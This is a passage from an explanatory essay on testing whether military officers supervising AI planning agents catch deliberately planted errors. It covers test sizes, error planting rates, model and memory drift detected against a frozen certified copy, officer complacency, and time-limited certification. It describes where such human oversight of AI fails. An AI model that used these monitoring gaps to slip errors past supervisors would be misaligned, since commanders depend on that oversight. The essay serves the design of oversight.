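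NASA has a standard test that uses 29 flawed specimens to show that an inspection method finds flaws at this rate and confidence. Its guidance on smaller tests applies to a specific inspector, method and flaw size, and includes false alarms. A headquarters would need to be equally specific. Testing each officer in clear weather and fog, at both normal and peak tempo, would require four sets of 29 errors, or 116 in total.

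Dividing the errors among 20 officers would save time but would measure only their average. If half of them catch every error and the other half catch 80%, the average is 90%, but a unit that depends on someone from the weaker half has an officer who misses 20% of errors.

The errors must also be independent. A damage-tolerance handbook on the website of AFGROW, a program that predicts crack growth, explains that repeated inspections of one crack give information only about that crack. Similarly, omitting the weather forecast from 29 plans is closer to planting one error than 29.

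Good officers will also often fail this test. An officer who catches 95% of errors on average has only a 23% chance of catching all 29. Failing therefore doesn't prove that an officer is below the standard, and a commander who dismissed everyone who failed would lose many capable people.

Testers must also decide how often to plant errors. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and an officer reviews 60 an hour, a test that planted errors at that rate would take about 480 hours, or 60 eight-hour shifts. At six errors an hour the test would take less than five hours, but the system would seem far worse to the officer than it really is. Planting one error per shift is a reasonable compromise. Officers would know that tests happen but not when.

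Testing during real operations could cause the kind of mistake the test is meant to detect. Hsu and colleagues would have the software block each planted proposal before it could take effect. A headquarters would also have to keep the false plan out of other units' displays and the agent's memory.

### When the system changes

At one planted error per shift, the test takes 29 shifts, and the system may change before it ends. Suppose an officer catches all 29 errors, but engineers replace the model after the fifteenth. Only 14 results concern the new model, and an officer who really catches 90% of errors would catch 14 in a row 23% of the time. The first 15 results still count only if there is a good argument that the new model's errors are as easy to notice, and those errors may be rarer and subtler.

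A new model can at least be identified by its version number. A new tool, such as a feed of allied reports, can introduce a kind of error that testers did not plant. Changes to the system's memory are the hardest to deal with because they happen every day and need no approval.

Richard and colleagues describe one way to detect such changes. Engineers keep a frozen copy of the certified system and run it many times on the same tasks to learn how much its answers normally vary. They then regularly give it a sample of the inputs that the working system receives. If the two systems' answers differ by more than the normal variation, the engineers should retest the working system. This can reveal that the system has changed, but they need a separate test to check whether the officer still catches its errors.

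Officers change as well, as they leave, grow tired or stop checking a system that has been right for months. Continuing to plant occasional errors would reveal a steep decline fairly quickly, since an officer who had come to catch only 60% of them would have a 92% chance of missing at least one of the next five. But an officer who catches 95% would still have a 23% chance of missing at least one, so a single miss is a reason for more testing rather than punishment.

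Someone has to examine these results over time, because a watch officer can't be expected to notice that the whole staff's rejection rate has been falling for three months. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns across many outputs and can have the system retrained or the work reorganised.

### Narrower claims with expiry dates

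Richard and colleagues accept that no test can support a claim as broad as "this agent is safe under human supervision". They think narrower claims are workable if the methods behind them mature. A force could approve an agent for one role under stated conditions, check the steps it takes as well as its final answer, and measure how much its behaviour varies between runs. Separate software could block certain actions outright. If it rejected every plan that removed the screen from an attacking force, the officer would no longer have to catch that error.

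Hsu and colleagues propose that each test result be valid for a set period and come with a list of changes that cancel it or require a partial retest. The watch officer's result might hold for 90 days, as long as there are no more than 20 plans an hour and the data sources stay the same. It would lapse earlier if engineers replaced the model or if the working system differed too much from its frozen copy. A new officer would need a new test. The right intervals are still guesswork, and Langer and colleagues leave open how often to retest after updates or staff changes.

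The approach is convincing for limited, repetitive work such as rerouting supply convoys, where testers can describe most of the conditions and mistakes are often reversible. It is less convincing for planning against an enemy. Developers of self-driving cars can list road types and weather, but an enemy will look for conditions that testers haven't listed. Many of the methods that Richard and colleagues recommend are also recent, and nobody has validated them in command and control.

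The rule for what happens after a test result expires matters as much as the expiry date, because the result may lapse in the middle of a battle. A commander is unlikely to switch off a useful system then unless the staff has practised an alternative, such as halving the number of plans per officer or adding a second reviewer.

### What armed forces have not published

No armed force appears to have published what share of planted errors its serving officers catch when supervising a fielded planning or targeting system at operational tempo. There are no public rejection rates for Maven, and no public results that follow the same officers from their first week with a system through several months of use. The Pentagon has not said how it will test the people who supervise Agent Network's agents. According to Richard and colleagues, there are still no criteria for acceptable levels of awareness,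 time and workload.

Some of this evidence may exist in classified form. An armed force could publish a useful summary without revealing targets or tactics. The summary would need to give the number and types of errors planted, how many the officers caught in time, how many sound plans they rejected, how many items they reviewed per hour, how long they had used the system, and how the system had changed since the test.
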